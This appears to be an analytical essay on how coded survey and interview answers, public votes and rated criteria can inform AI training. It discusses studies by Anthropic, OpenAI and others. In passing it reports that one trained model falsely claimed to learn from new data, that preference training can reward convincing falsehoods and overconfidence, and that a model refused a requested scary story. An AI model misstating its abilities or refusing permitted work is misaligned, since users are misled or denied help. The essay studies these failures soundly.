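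A closer match between human and machine analyses would not settle the dispute, because Braun and Clarke don't accept resemblance even between two human analyses as evidence of quality. But their objection doesn't show that a model's counts are wrong. A model might find 95% of the answers that mention grief without understanding anything about it. For a published percentage, De Paoli's approach of testing the output is right, but the test should measure accuracy, not just resemblance.

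Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, make similar objections to Anthropic's study of 81,000 people. They argue that an AI interviewer has no life history to draw on and can't reflect on how it affects the conversation. They say it still isn't neutral, because it can reproduce the stereotypes in its training data and the worldview of its developers. They suggest that someone who grew up poor, for example, may talk more freely about debt to a person with a similar past. That is plausible, though someone ashamed of their debts might prefer an AI interviewer.

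Most of this criticism concerns the interviewing rather than the coding, but the demand that researchers disclose the viewpoint behind an interpretation applies to both. Claude can't do this the way the PRISM coder did, but the people who wrote its instructions and approved its categories can. In its report on a pilot of the interviewer, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that its analysis reflected its researchers' interests and that others might reach different conclusions. Readers would learn more from the lists of categories that the researchers considered and rejected.

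### Asking the person who wrote the answer

The most direct way to check a code, whether a person or a model assigned it, is to ask the respondent what they meant, but researchers rarely do this. The carer, for example, could tell them what she meant by "straight answers".

Anthropic asked the 1,250 professionals interviewed in its pilot to rate the interview on a seven-point scale. About 97% gave a score of five or more for how well the conversation had captured their thoughts, and 97.6% did so for satisfaction. These ratings don't check the coding, because an AI tool grouped the transcripts into themes afterwards and the rating questions didn't cover whether those themes were right. The tool could still have put accurately captured thoughts in the wrong category.

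To check the codes, Anthropic could have shown a few hundred participants the label given to their main wish. People tend to accept a summary that sounds reasonable, as one participant did when Claude suggested that he wanted to free up "mental bandwidth", so it would be better to offer two or three plausible labels along with "none of these". Researchers should also ask soon after the interview, since someone who replies months later may be reporting a new opinion. With 400 replies, the margin of error for the share of labels that people accepted would be at most five percentage points.

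Braun and Clarke say that asking participants to validate findings doesn't suit many kinds of qualitative research. This makes sense for their own method. One theme they admire, from a study in which people wrote stories about weight loss, is that losing weight is good for every woman. The theme describes an assumption behind the stories. A participant could share that assumption without recognising it, so her denial wouldn't refute the analysis.

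"This person wants truthfulness" is a different kind of claim, because it is about what she was asking for. If she says she meant "keep it short", the researchers should remove her from the count of people who asked for truth, even if every coder had put her there. Her reply still can't show whether the codebook's categories are sensible, and she may not know what she would prefer after using such an AI for a month.

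## When coded answers can inform what an AI is trained to do

Suppose the researchers go back to the carer, and she confirms that she wants accurate answers and an AI that admits when it isn't sure. A developer can then trust the codes on her answer. But anyone who uses answers like hers to decide how to train a model is also making assumptions about what she would choose in practice, how many people agree with her, and what a developer owes them.

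### The steps from an answer to a training target

The table follows one of her wishes.

| Step | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The text says it | She wrote "say so when you're not sure" | Reliable and valid coding |
| The person wants it | She would rather have such an AI than one that always sounds certain | Her confirmation, or her choices between real responses |
| A given share of a population wants it | One in ten British adults agree with her | Accurate coding, a suitable sample, and a question that gave everyone a chance to say so |
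| The wish is informed and stable | She still wants it after a month of hedged answers | Experience of the alternatives, and the same answer when asked again |
| The wish has a claim on the model | The developer should train for it | An argument about fairness, harm and who should decide |

Good coding establishes the first step and supports part of the third. The rest of the third step depends on who answered and what they were asked.

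The second step can fail even if the coder understood the answer. The carer wants an AI to stop telling her to see a doctor, but she may still want it to tell that to a man who has just described chest pains. Some PRISM respondents made this distinction themselves. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that respondents occasionally contrasted what users want with the "greater good". A code like "wants fewer refusals" can mean that someone wants this for themselves or for everyone.

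People also ask for things without knowing the trade-offs. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite an experiment in which making models warmer also made them less accurate. Respondents who asked for both friendliness and truth didn't know they might have to choose between them. The researchers recommend that future studies tell people about such trade-offs.

A survey of what people want can't by itself settle what a model should be trained to do. Even if most users wanted a model to flatter them, a developer could have good reasons to refuse. A blind user would also have a reasonable claim to a model that works with her screen reader, even if only one user in a thousand were blind.

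### What each use of the answers requires

One answer, read carefully, is enough to show that a wish exists. One PRISM respondent described an AI that refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. A developer could try that request on its current model the same day and would not need an agreement coefficient to do so.

Ranking wishes by how often people mention them can help a developer decide what to study first, if plausible coding errors and reasonable changes to the codebook wouldn't change the order. In the PRISM study, truthfulness stays first under such errors and changes, but no value reliably ranks second. Because the number of mentions doesn't measure how much people care, researchers should ask about importance separately.

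To estimate what share of people want something, researchers need a sample that represents the population and a reference sample for correcting coding errors. If a decision depends on the number, they should also confirm it with a closed question. Developers seldom need such a precise number. For example, the case for training an AI to be truthful is much the same whether 40% or 50% of people ask for truth, because hardly anyone asks for falsehood.

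To compare groups, researchers need to check the coding in each group and whether people across groups mean the same thing by the same words. This is especially important if a developer plans to give countries different default settings, because a coding error would then change how the model responds to people.

Setting a rule for an AI is the most demanding use of coded answers, because the rule also covers cases that no respondent described. One PRISM respondent didn't want abusive language "unless expressly requested". A coder would probably record this as a wish for politeness, and a model trained on that code alone might refuse if the same person asked it to write a villain's insults for a novel. Before adopting a rule, a developer needs to write down its exceptions, show people how a model would behave under it, and find out who would be worse off.

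### Voting on a constitution

Researchers can avoid some of the guesswork by letting people vote on written statements. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,002 American adults, selected to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. The team, from Anthropic and the research organisation Collective Intelligence Project, wanted the public to write a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. During training, an AI picks the response in each pair that better fits a principle, and the model learns to produce responses like the ones picked.

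Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a constitution can't give a model the means to do so. To choose among the rest, they used a score called group-aware consensus. Software first sorted participants into groups that voted alike, which produced one group with about two-thirds of the participants and another with a third. The score is the share of one group that agreed with a statement multiplied by the share of the other that did:

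score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

The cut-off was 0.723. A statement that 86% of each group agreed with would score 0.74 and pass. A statement that 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group agreed with would score 0.69 and fail, even though 88% of all participants agreed with it.

The researchers kept the public's 95 highest-scoring ideas to match the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, partly so that the two models would be comparable. Chance probably affected which ideas made the list. Each of the 275 statements received at most about 140 votes on average. Half of the statements scored above 0.70, and if the votes were spread evenly, a score near the cut-off has a margin of error of about 0.1 either way.

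### How far voting avoids coding

Voting solves one of the worst problems with coded answers, which is that nobody can tell what it means when someone doesn't mention something. Few people might think to ask for an AI that adapts to people with disabilities, but participants saw that principle and agreed with it, so it became part of the public constitution. Anthropic's own constitution had no close equivalent.

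Even when participants vote on statements, researchers still have to code them. Two researchers independently split the statements into distinct ideas, and three merged the ones they considered duplicates. They settled disagreements by discussion, and the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed. Participants never voted on the merged versions. For example, the researchers combined three statements into one principle that calls for responses that encourage the common good, inspire peaceful dialogue and help communities flourish.

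Merging also affects how much each idea counts in training, because the researchers gave all principles equal weight. Their final list has 75 principles, and at least eight concern truth or accuracy. If they had merged those eight into one, truth would have counted for much less without any participant changing a vote. Splitting or merging codes can also change a published percentage, but here it can change how a model behaves.

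The researchers then reworded each statement as an instruction to choose between responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They tried to change as little as possible, but some results are odd, such as "Choose the response that is least scary." When they asked the model trained on these principles for a very scary story about death, it declined, while a model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. People who voted against a scary AI were probably thinking of an AI that frightens its users, not one that writes a scary story on request.

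Another principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". Participants presumably wanted an AI that learns from its mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model trained on this principle replied "Absolutely!" and said that it became smarter with more data. The other model correctly replied that it didn't learn from new experiences. The training had rewarded the first model for sounding as if it learns rather than for learning, which conflicts with the principles about honesty.

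The carer might still have preferred the public's constitution. Anthropic's version barred the model from offering medical advice but allowed general questions about medicine. The researchers had included a statement against giving official medical or legal advice among the first 21 statements, but the public's final list contained nothing like it.

### What the vote could settle

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step toward more democratic AI but points out that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring method was meant to limit this by requiring support from both groups, but it protects only groups that the software finds. Suppose a minority makes up 3% of participants and all its members are in the larger group. If they all vote against a statement, they lower that group's agreement by less than five percentage points.

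Requiring consensus also removes the hardest questions. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. The constitution includes neither, because neither had enough support across the groups. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model. They found that participants mostly agreed with each other, but people can more easily agree that an AI should be respectful than on what it should say about abortion.

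The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine areas they tested, such as disability, and did about as well as the other at language and maths. This is good evidence that a publicly sourced constitution can produce a usable model, but it isn't evidence that the model does what participants voted for, which the researchers say they didn't measure directly. A year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow particular principles.

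The examples they offer instead depend on someone's reading of the model's replies. For instance, they asked the public's model about a principle against giving information without high confidence in it, and recorded its reply as agreement. But the reply's endorsement of accuracy was followed by a warning that withholding or qualifying information because of low confidence "could limit transparency", so another reader could reasonably have coded it as disagreement.

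### Asking people to judge responses

OpenAI has tested a more concrete approach, in which people judge examples of what a model might say. The company had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people when it published *Sharing the latest Model Spec* in February 2025. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a further exercise, in which about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on which people might disagree. For each request, they ranked four possible responses and explained their ranking.

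A reasoning model ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, which participants didn't read, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI doesn't specify whether this figure counts pairs of responses. If it does, random rankings would have matched people half the time, so 80% is only 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The reasoning model had also been trained on human preference data, which OpenAI acknowledges probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training and not from what the Model Spec says.

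Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn them into proposed changes. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher reviewed people's preferences and drafted the changes, then a reasoning model coded each person's explanation as supporting a change, refuting it or not mentioning it. OpenAI gives no figure for how well the model's coding matched human coding.

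Human reading still seemed to have advantages. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want a model to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed.

OpenAI's staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and practical limits. They adopted some, deferred others and set some aside "based on principle or feasibility". It made sense not to apply the rankings directly, because a participant comparing four responses to a political question has no reason to think about what happens if a campaign generates millions of them. But OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, and it acknowledges that it would have to ask people about a change to find out whether they support it.

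### A scoring system built from people's criteria

Part of the same team later published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which records what participants thought a good response should contain. Each participant rated six criteria for a request on a scale from −10 to 10 and could add others. One criterion for a question about universal basic income was to use evidence from real trials. Language models removed criteria they classified as unclear, contradictory or irrelevant, leaving about 15,000 for 986 requests. The researchers released this set and a shorter one, in which language models and human reviewers had merged and cut the criteria to about four per request.

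These criteria are much closer to training instructions than "wants truthfulness" is, and they show why people preferred one response to another. But the researchers still had to decide whose criteria count. When a participant wrote a new criterion, only that participant rated it, because the others never saw it. In the full set, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with a single rater and the same average. This formula gives participants' own criteria less weight than the ones the researchers supplied, though far more than if weight rose in proportion to the number of raters.

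The shorter set is supposed to contain only compatible criteria. One request came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Many people would see a conflict between two of its four criteria: that the response should avoid expressing personal opinions, and that it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. One of OpenAI's models also received credit for making this affirmation, although its reply mainly recommends kindness and respect, and its suggested script leaves a blank for what the family believes.

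In a follow-up, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the requests. When two responses had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the average ranking of everyone who judged a request on about three-quarters of pairs, so they are more useful for describing what a group wants than for guessing what a particular person wants.

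Hitzig and colleagues recommend the criteria mainly for diagnosing models' behaviour and for controlled training experiments. If a developer trained a model only to score highly on them, the model might learn to write long responses that meet every criterion, and it could pick up participants' biases. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment, OpenAI's work on public input, as one of the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

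### What Anthropic says its interviews changed

Anthropic makes a more modest claim about its 81,000 interviews, writing that they give a sense of what people want from AI, "which informs how we build Claude". In the section on what comes next, however, it doesn't identify any change to Claude's training or behaviour. It says the interviews reinforced the importance of work already under way and raised new questions. The most specific result is a further study of whether Claude improves people's lives over time. Anthropic also links the wish for societal transformation to its existing work with scientists and nonprofits, and says the most common concerns are guiding further research and "updating our thinking".

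The interviews are good enough evidence for these purposes. To justify a study of wellbeing, Anthropic needs to know that many users hope AI will improve their lives, and it makes little difference whether 9% or 14% expressed a particular version of that hope. It would need much stronger evidence to justify a rule about, for example, when Claude should encourage a lonely user to call a friend. The interviews show that some people value Claude's emotional support and fear depending on it, but not how they want Claude to act when the two conflict.

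### Does hallucination show that developers missed the wish?

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale use their coded answers to criticise the most common way of training AI on human preferences. In this method, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the AI to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The researchers argue that this misses what people want, for two main reasons. First, people mean different and sometimes incompatible things by "truth", and a single reward model is unlikely to capture them all. Second, models from well-funded companies still hallucinate, or state falsehoods as facts, despite people's clear demand for accuracy.

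The first argument is partly right. Someone who wants expert consensus and someone who distrusts experts can't both be satisfied with the same answer about vaccines. But they would probably want the same answer about when a bridge opened. The study also doesn't report how many people hold each view of truth. A reward model can learn to prefer expert sources for one question and several viewpoints for another, but it can't satisfy both people when they want different answers to the same question, unless it has information about who is asking.

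Comparisons also don't show why someone made a choice, how much they care about it, or whether it reflects what they want personally or what they think is good for everyone. People can include this information in a written answer, which is a reason to collect written answers as well, whatever causes hallucination.

The second argument is weaker, because developers can know what people want and still be unable to provide it. The lack of a cure for Alzheimer's, for example, doesn't show that medical researchers are unaware that people want one. AI developers have noticed the demand for accuracy. The Anthropic constitution that Huang and colleagues used for comparison already included instructions to avoid inaccurate and misleading responses. The Model Spec has sections on expressing uncertainty and avoiding factual errors, and OpenAI found particularly high agreement between its participants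 and the document on honesty and humility.

Another explanation preserves part of the researchers' argument. Developers may know that people want accuracy, but the people comparing responses may be unable to tell which one is accurate. A reward model trained on their choices would then learn to prefer whatever sounds convincing. This explanation fits a finding Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite, that models' confidence closely matches their accuracy before this stage of training but is often too high afterwards. If this is the cause, another survey showing that people want truth wouldn't help. Developers would need raters who can check the facts, or some other way to reward accuracy.

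### Fifty conversations

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also compared what people said they wanted with how those people behaved. They drew a random sample of 50 conversations between PRISM participants and language models and checked the factual claims, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors. In two other cases, the model claimed it could help with a language-learning task and then failed to.

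In two cases, a user chose the response with the most mistakes. The researchers suggest such choices could make a model less truthful without the user realising it.

Two instances show that this can happen, but not how often. To know that, we would also need to know how many users had a choice between more and less accurate responses, and how many chose the more accurate one. Someone choosing at random between two responses would pick the less accurate one half the time. Nine out of 12 is an error rate of 75%, but with so few responses the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The conversations also date from late 2023, so they are weak evidence about the accuracy of current models.

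The researchers don't say whether those two users were among the 49% who had asked for truthfulness. PRISM links participants' written answers to their conversations, so someone could check on a larger scale whether people who asked for truthfulness chose inaccurate responses less often than everyone else. If they didn't, that would suggest they can't recognise errors, or that they care less about truth than they said. Researchers could separate these explanations by marking the errors for half of the participants and seeing whether their choices change.

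Until someone runs that test, it would be wrong to treat the choices as people's real preferences and dismiss the written answers. Someone who picks a false answer without knowing it is false hasn't shown that they like falsehoods, so what they wrote is probably the better guide to what they want. Choices are more informative about qualities people can see for themselves. If someone asks for thorough answers but always picks the short one, a developer should probably go by the choices.

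### Whether a wish has a claim on the model

Some philosophers argue that the way developers arrive at a model's principles matters most. As Huang and colleagues explain, Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that the task is to identify principles that "are widely held to be fair", rather than to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. One way to identify them is to use a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. People who dislike a principle may then accept it because they accept how it was chosen. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale agree with Gabriel that alignment is a political problem and conclude that model providers should consider adapting to different people's values.

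Gabriel and Geoff Keeling go further in *A matter of principle?* (2025). They argue that an AI's behaviour has to be justifiable to the people it affects, who hold different values, and that the AI should follow whatever principles a fair process produces. Coded answers can inform that process, for example by showing what people disagree about, but a behaviour isn't justified just because a high percentage of answers favour it. Studies of users also leave out some of the people affected, such as a patient who has never used Claude but whose doctor relies on it.

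In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences don't capture the full content of people's values. They propose that the target for an AI should be standards suited to its social role, which the people affected would negotiate, instead of preferences. For the carer's hospital letters, a developer would then ask what a good medical interpreter owes a family, instead of how many people want fewer refusals. The carer's answer would still be useful, because it describes one way a cautious interpreter can fail.

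Supporters of direct public input reply, with good reason, that without the public, mostly the staff of a few companies will decide what counts as fair or as a good standard. Some supporters also try to collect more considered views than a survey does. *OpenAI x DFT* reports an OpenAI-funded trial with 500 participants sampled to represent the US population. It covered divisive subjects, such as how a chatbot should respond to a request for advice about abortion. The organisers wanted to identify people's "wisest" moral intuitions and arrange them in a "moral graph" for training models. This partly answers the objection that wishes are uninformed, but the result depends on how the process decides which intuitions are wise.

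In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) object that surveys give the public too little power. They cite a ladder of citizen participation on which attitude surveys belong to the fourth of eight levels, "consultation", where people supply information and someone else decides what to do with it. By this standard, coding 80,508 interviews is also consultation. Voting on a constitution gives participants more influence, though the researchers still chose the cut-off and wrote the final text.

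The philosophical arguments and the case for public input are compatible if developers use coded answers as evidence in a decision and give the public some part in making it. They conflict only if a developer claims that the decision follows from the percentages alone.

### Minority wishes and old answers

Percentages are a poor way to decide what a developer owes a small group. A wish that 2% of people express may be trivial, or it may come from people to whom a model's behaviour matters far more than to others. General surveys can also misrepresent small groups. Tahaei and colleagues describe British surveys in which one agency found that 1% of Bangladeshi women smoked and another found 6%, while figures for the majority showed no such discrepancy. If a rule mainly affects blind users or people in a mental health crisis, a developer should study those people directly instead of relying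 on the few in a general sample.

Developers can sometimes satisfy a minority without imposing its wish on everyone. The PRISM respondents who were undecided about guardrails often suggested letting users override them after a warning. A setting like that can serve two groups that want opposite things, although it won't work when they disagree about harm to someone else.

Coded answers can also go out of date. The PRISM answers are three years old, and people who complained about invented facts in 2023 were describing models that few still use. Anthropic treats its late-2025 survey of Americans as a baseline and plans to repeat it regularly, which is the right approach. Broad wishes probably last longer than specific complaints, as Hobbs and Green found for opinions about health care.

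Developers should be careful when a wish becomes less common in survey answers. If a company fixes a fault, fewer people will mention it in the next survey, even if they still care about it. A company that then relaxed its efforts could bring the fault back. Before dropping a target, it should ask people directly whether they would mind losing what they now have.

### When the developer asks, codes and decides

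Anthropic wrote the interview questions, built the interviewer and the classifiers, published the results and will decide what to do about them. OpenAI controlled a similar process. Each company's interests can affect the outcome even if it acts in good faith, because every stage involves judgments that could reasonably go another way.

The starting material can limit what people say. OpenAI based its requests on principles in its Model Spec, so participants had little chance to raise subjects the document overlooks. The company also says it is less likely to adopt changes that would go higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy of rules. That may be sensible for safety, but it means public input has the least effect on the most important rules.

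Some wishes are about AI companies rather than their models. In Anthropic's survey, 27% of Americans put slowing AI development for safety among the top three actions that would best ensure AI benefits humanity. Training a model on a constitution can't slow AI development, so researchers looking for training principles would probably discard this answer as irrelevant. Huang and colleagues warn that their own method could distract from the need for public input into how companies are run.

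Tahaei and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often put business interests ahead of society's needs when they consult the public. The problem extends beyond companies. Of the 44 papers with public surveys about AI that they reviewed, 38 had no feedback from participants at the design stage.

Publishing the data lets outsiders try other ways of combining people's answers. Huang and colleagues released the anonymised votes and the code they used to build the constitution, and OpenAI released its participants' responses. Interviews are harder to publish because they contain private details, but a company could let independent researchers recode a random sample under confidentiality rules. This would be worth doing even if the company's coding is accurate, since only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

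A developer could also state, before seeing the results, which findings would lead it to change a rule, and later publish the proposals it rejected and its reasons. It could then go back to some of the people whose answers prompted a change. The carer, for example, could read two responses to one of her mother's hospital letters, one written under the old rule and one under the new, and say whether the new one is what she asked for.
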